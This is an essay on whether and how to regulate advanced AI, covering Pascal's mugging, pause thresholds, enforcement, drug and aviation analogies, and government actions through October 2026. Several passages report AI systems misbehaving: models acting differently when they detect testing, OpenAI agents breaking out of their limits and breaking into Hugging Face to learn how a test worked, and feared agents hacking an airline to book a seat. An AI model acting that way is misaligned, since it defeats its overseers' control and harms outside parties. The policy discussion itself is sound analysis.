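A rule that multiplies probabilities by stakes can be exploited, just as a rule that ignores probability can. In a dialogue by Bostrom, an unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, promising to return the next day with a much larger reward. Pascal is almost certain that the man is lying, so the mugger raises his offer until even a tiny chance of the reward seems worth more than the wallet. Philosophers use "Pascal's mugging" for any case in which a tiny probability of an enormous gain or loss outweighs every other consideration.

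Extinction is a large enough loss to have this effect. With 8 billion people alive, a one in a billion chance of extinction means eight expected deaths, which would not justify much. But if extinction would also prevent the lives of 10 quadrillion future people, the same chance is equivalent to 10 million deaths. A government that simply multiplied the probability by the number of lives would prefer a measure with a one in a billion chance of preventing extinction to one that was certain to save a million people.

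The box argument becomes a Pascal's mugging when it rests only on a description of how the world might end and the size of that loss. It is not a mugging if there is good evidence that the chance is 1 or 5 percent. People insure their houses against fires that are much less likely than that, and at such odds the lives of people already born are reason enough to act. Even in discussing the strong precautionary principle, Sunstein assumes that it applies only to risks with some scientific plausibility.

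Premise 4 depends on how much a measure changes the probability of catastrophe. Someone who puts that probability at 10 percent can still fall for a Pascal's mugging if the only argument for making developers fill in a new form is that it has a one in a billion chance of averting the end of the world. With a chance that small, the form might just as easily cause the disaster by distracting an engineer. The two possibilities cancel out, as Ord and colleagues said of dropping a pencil.

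### Would governments make it worse?

Maxwell Tabarrok argued in *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (April 2024) that people who fear AI should not want governments to control it. In his view, governments care about the next election and their own territory, while most of the harm from an existential catastrophe would fall outside both. They also compete with other governments for military power and do favours for small, well-organised groups. He cited nuclear technology as a warning, because governments regulated it strictly yet raced to build the most dangerous weapons in history while holding back civilian power stations.

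Tabarrok added that even successful campaigns can backfire. The American environmental movement of the 1970s won laws including one that requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of projects before approving them. He complained that this law now hinders clean energy, because oil and gas have exemptions from it that solar and wind farms lack. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified to Congress in 2023, a senator quoted his warning about a threat to humanity's existence and suggested that Altman might have meant AI's effect on jobs.

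One reader found it odd to distrust governments for being short-sighted and then leave the matter to companies that care about the next quarter's profits. Tabarrok replied that owners care about the future because it affects what they can sell their property for. A retiring farmer, for example, will not ruin the soil in his last season, because the soil is part of what he sells. But a company's share price does not include most of the harm the company might do to everyone else, and it cannot fall below zero even if the company causes many deaths.

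On the Effective Altruism Forum, where Tabarrok also posted the essay, a user called tlevin objected that it showed only that governments will regulate AI badly by default. Tabarrok answered that campaigning for one rule has side effects, because fear of AI can also be used to support many bad rules. Tlevin replied that other people will push for bad rules anyway, and that Tabarrok would have to explain why AI law should resemble his environmental example and not the Clean Air Act or the bans on leaded petrol and CFCs to show that campaigning for particular rules does harm. Choosing which past laws to compare with AI law is a reference class problem, like choosing which past technologies to compare with AI.

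Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI and later founded the AI Futures Project, was frustrated by Tabarrok's essay. He wrote that supporters of regulation know it often misfires, but think they have to try because unregulated development is even more likely to end in doom.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected to arguments of this form. He argued that if you think the world is probably doomed, your best hope is that you are wrong, so you should avoid drastic steps that could ruin a world that would have been fine. He thought the regulation favoured by the most pessimistic people had a significant chance of causing an existential catastrophe itself, through totalitarianism or because governments might be worse than companies at preventing misalignment.

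Kokotajlo replied that he had said only that regulation often goes badly, not that it is terrible. The same is true of surgery on a patient who will probably die without it. He also didn't want more regulation in general. At a minimum, he wanted companies to have to tell the public what their internal systems can do, and explain in writing what goals those systems are supposed to have and why anyone should believe they have them. At the other extreme, he suggested a single United Nations project in which many countries would vote on each major training run.

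The surgery comparison supports Kokotajlo only if AI is extremely dangerous, and Ngo's point was that this assessment might be wrong. But his objection is weak against the reporting rule. If AI turns out to be safe, the rule will have created some unnecessary paperwork, whereas a world project that controlled all advanced AI could do lasting damage.

### The 0.7 percent threshold

In the same discussion, Matthew Barnett, the critic of AI analogies, proposed a test for whether a pause in AI development would be worthwhile. He cares a great deal about people alive now. About 0.7 percent of people die each year, and very advanced AI might have saved them, so by this test a one-year pause would have to reduce the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.7 percentage points.

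With 8 billion people alive, 0.7 percent is 56 million. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, the pause breaks even when it reduces the probability of catastrophe by about 0.7 percentage points, which also saves 56 million people on average. The exact figure is slightly lower because some people who die during the pause would otherwise have died in the catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe without a pause is *r* and the pause reduces it by *d*, a person's chance of surviving is 1 − *r* without the pause and 0.993 × (1 − *r* + *d*) with it. When *r* is 10 percent, these chances are equal if *d* is 0.63 percentage points.

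| Pause | Share of deaths that AI would have prevented | Reduction in risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | All | 0.7 points |
| 1 year | Half | 0.35 points |
| 10 years | All | 6.8 points |
| 15 years | All | 10 points |

Kokotajlo agreed with Barnett that 0.7 percent was the threshold for people who mostly want to help those alive today, but they disagreed about whether a pause would clear it. Kokotajlo guessed that a year's pause just before the arrival of artificial general intelligence would improve the odds by at least ten percentage points. Barnett thought hardly anything could help that much, because he put the whole chance of doom at not much more than 10 percent. He found it plausible that a pause would clear the threshold, but doubted the explanations people had given of how it would make AI safer.

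The length of the pause matters as well as the size of the risk. Kokotajlo guessed that one year would bring about half the benefit of ten. If ten years would reduce the risk by four percentage points and one year by two, the one-year pause easily passes Barnett's test, but the ten-year pause fails it. Zoellner put the chance of doom at 2 to 20 percent, but at less than 1 percent if human-level AI arrives after 2040. On those figures, a fifteen-year delay would be worthwhile for people alive now if the chance of doom is 20 percent, but not if it is 2 percent.

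Barnett deliberately left future generations out of the calculation. Counting them would greatly lower the threshold, because they would lose everything if humanity went extinct and very little from a year's delay. But he did not want to sacrifice everyone he loves for a slightly better chance that the species survives, and he thought morality allows people to care more about those close to them.

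It also assumes that AI would start saving everyone immediately. A new cancer drug would still need testing and manufacturing, and AI might never prevent some deaths. Both considerations lower the threshold further. But AI might also relieve poverty and illness, which raises it. A pause might increase the danger if careful developers obeyed it and reckless ones did not. The 0.7 points must be net of any such harm.

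### How far a pause would have to reach

A pause can reduce the risk only if it holds. The economist Robin Hanson argued on his blog Overcoming Bias that enforcing one would in effect require a world government. By his estimate, the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year for four years. At that rate, a task that costs a billion dollars to do with AI today would cost a million in three years. A treaty between the United States and China might cover everyone able to build dangerous systems now, but it would soon have to cover many more countries, companies and kinds of computer.

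Some proposals apply only to the most powerful current systems, so older systems would no longer be regulated once newer ones surpassed them. Hanson replied that if the rules hold back the leaders, others will catch up and need regulating too. He also saw no clear line between AI and other software, so he expected the regulator's authority to spread. International bodies have mostly been able to criticize countries but not compel them. The power to compel them would amount to Bostrom's strong global governance, which Hanson presents as a drawback of regulation.

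He may overestimate how fast the rules would have to spread. AI gets cheaper partly because companies spend heavily to improve it, and a pause would cut that spending. Countries have also restrained some technologies for decades without a world government. For instance, hardly anyone has tried to genetically engineer human babies, and a Chinese court imprisoned the scientist who did. But many governments see a military or economic advantage in AI that few saw in that work.

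The fear of losing such an advantage can also be a reason to have no rules. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, criticises the belief that a country can make itself secure by dismantling safety rules to win the AI race. He accepts that AI creates real national security problems, but thinks they call for stronger regulation.

Hanson also objected that people learn to control things mostly by working with examples of them, so they would learn little about controlling powerful AI while a pause kept it from existing. One reader answered that companies in a hurry make careless mistakes and could use a pause to apply what they already know. The reader attributed nearly half the risk of an unregulated race to foolish mistakes. If that is right, even a short pause with no new discoveries could help a lot.

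### The climber and the chalk

Safety measures can also do harm by working well for a while. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would let her climb higher before she fell, so she would die instead of breaking a few bones. A friend who knew this should refuse to give her the chalk.

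Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A serious safety failure will certainly happen at some point. (They define it as one directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

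It follows that people should not adopt the safety measures. The argument does not apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean scalpels do not become more dangerous over time.

Failure may not be certain if safety improves faster than the danger grows, but Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne doubt that it will. Every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and each improvement in safety is harder than the last, whereas destruction requires no precision. They think measures to limit the damage have the same weaknesses.

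A better reply is that the argument looks only at the first failure. The philosophers give an example in which this is a mistake. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it means that the first attack hits the much larger town, but you should still save it. The philosophers answer that nobody can be sure the later AI disasters will happen regardless, and that an early failure might help to prevent them. That is possible, but then an early failure is worth having only if it slows the development of more powerful AI. OpenAI did pause some of its work after its agents broke out of their limits in 2026, though one company's pause does not stop the others.

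If the argument succeeds, it counts most against rules that make powerful AI safe enough to sell, when the sales then pay for something more powerful. It does not count against limits on computing hardware or on some kinds of research, because these would restrict how powerful AI becomes. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne mention both kinds of limit as possible consequences of their view.

### Drugs, aircraft and reactors

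The best-known proposal for AI is a rule of that kind. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, defended the ban against Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI plan, in a debate published as The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. Tegmark modeled his approach on drug approval, which requires a company to satisfy independent experts that a medicine's benefits outweigh its harms before selling it. He wanted AI companies to meet the same requirement.

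| Model | What the developer or state must do | What makes it work | Does AI supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug approval | Show in trials that the benefits outweigh the harms | Known people at risk; harms that appear in a small trial | Only in part |
| Aircraft certification | Show that parts and suppliers meet technical standards | Separate parts that engineers understand; many flights to learn from | Hardly, though incident reporting has begun |
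| Reactor licensing | Calculate that a meltdown is rare enough | Known ways to fail, with measurable rates | No |
| International inspection | Let inspectors measure dangerous material | Material that is scarce and easy to measure | For chips before training, not for finished models |

Ball first objected that nobody could define superintelligence in a law without also banning useful systems. Tegmark replied that the law need not mention superintelligence. After the drug thalidomide caused thousands of babies to be born with malformed limbs, regulators required trials that can reveal side effects of any kind, rather than banning medicines that damage limbs. An AI law could likewise list unacceptable harms, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons, and leave it to companies to show that their systems would not cause them.

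This solves the problem of definition but not the problem of evidence. Bronwyn Howell, interviewed in AEI's *Regulating AI*, pointed out that the people a new medicine might harm are fairly obviously those who take it, and that scientists have some idea in advance of what dose would be unsafe. AI can harm people who have never used it, and it has no equivalent of a dose. An AI system might also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. And while a drug trial can go wrong without harming anyone outside it, a failed trial of a system able to end the world might harm people outside the trial.

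Ball thought aviation showed how regulation works in practice. The authorities check many small claims, such as whether the metal in a turbine blade meets a standard and whether the company that made it manages risk properly. They do not ask a manufacturer to prove that its plane will never crash. An AI system has no separate parts like turbine blades for inspectors to approve, but they could still check how a company handles security, testing and accidents.

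Tegmark also cited nuclear reactors. He said that before a company may start building one, it must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years. Engineers can do this because they know how pumps and valves fail and how often. Nobody can make such a calculation for an AI system. The standard would also be far too lax for a technology that might cause human extinction. With 8 billion people alive, a one in 10,000 chance of extinction each year means 800,000 expected deaths a year.

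Ball worried most about what a regulator with such wide authority would do. Because AI affects nearly every job, he expected established industries to demand that developers also prove their systems would not put people out of work. He preferred to let people sue for damages and to develop standards gradually from experience. But he admitted that lawsuits can't deal with the largest risks. If someone used an AI system to start a pandemic that did $100 trillion of damage, the victims could bankrupt OpenAI and still recover only a small part of their losses.

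Tegmark argued that learning from accidents suits cars and fire but not hydrogen bombs, where one mistake is too many. The disagreement is therefore again about premise 3. Ball put the chance of doom at 0.01 percent, though he later wrote that he had made the number up on the spot. If the chance is that low, no pause could meet Barnett's threshold, because even eliminating the risk would lower it by only 0.01 percentage points.

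New evidence did change Ball's mind about a smaller measure. In 2024 he opposed a California bill on catastrophic AI risks, partly because he doubted that the next models would help anyone make biological weapons. Then OpenAI released o1, which worked through problems step by step and did much better at biology and hacking. In 2025 he supported a narrower California law, SB 53, which makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. That law is very close to the response Sunstein recommends for moderate evidence, and to Kokotajlo's minimum.

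### What governments had done by October 2026

Reactor builders must get permission before they start work, but neither the United States nor the European Union requires AI developers to get permission before they train a powerful model. The steps the two have taken so far resemble weapons controls, accident reporting and company audits.

The most drastic step came after a model's release. According to the security expert Bruce Schneier in *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (Schneier on Security), Anthropic released its Fable model on 9 June 2026, and on 12 June the US government declared it a dangerous munition and used its export powers to bar all foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans, so it shut off access for everyone.

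Export controls suit goods that are hard to copy and that few countries can make. Schneier thought they would achieve little here, because the problem was the general improvement in AI rather than one model. Much of a system's ability comes from its "harness", the ordinary software that connects a model to tools such as web search. Improving a harness doesn't require a large data centre. A company in Prague had already reproduced some of Anthropic's results in computer security with a smaller, cheaper model. Schneier assumed that other leading models were at most a few months behind and open-source models less than a year, so a ban could gain only a little time.

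He agreed that the time would be valuable if the world used it to decide what to do, but he saw no institution that could organise that. Anthropic released an updated model, Fable 5.1, on 1 September (9to5Mac, *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here*, September 2026), so the order had not ended the product line.

Schneier said that Pandora's box is already open and that people must make the best of it. He feared that AI systems would find harmful ways to carry out innocent requests, such as hacking an airline to book a seat on a full flight, though he knew of no case where one had. A month later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to find out how a test worked. Schneier's remedy was publicly funded, open-source AI whose makers would disclose their choices about safety. This would make companies' claims easier to check, but it would also give more people access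 to capable systems, which is hard to reconcile with his own warning about people who want to do harm.

The European Union's approach is closer to aviation regulation. Its AI Act applies special duties to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses such risk. Developers of these models must record serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the EU's AI Office. As passed in 2024, the Act also lets the European Commission, from August 2026, demand information, have a model withdrawn from the market and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Hanson would expect a fixed threshold to cover more and more developers as computing gets cheaper.

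Incident reporting is useful only if it covers the right incidents. The Institute for Law & AI warns in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the scope of the Act's reporting duty is uncertain because it depends on how "serious incident" is defined. The Act defines a serious incident by the resulting harm, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure. The duty might therefore not cover a case where an AI system escaped its limits during a test but hurt nobody, even though air safety investigators learn a great deal from similar near misses.

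The most recent federal step in the United States is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026). The accord is modeled on financial auditing. Financial audits work because accountants share standards for a company's books and because a company that deceives its auditor can be prosecuted. AI auditors have no agreed standard for showing that a system is under control, and companies can ignore the accord without breaking the law.
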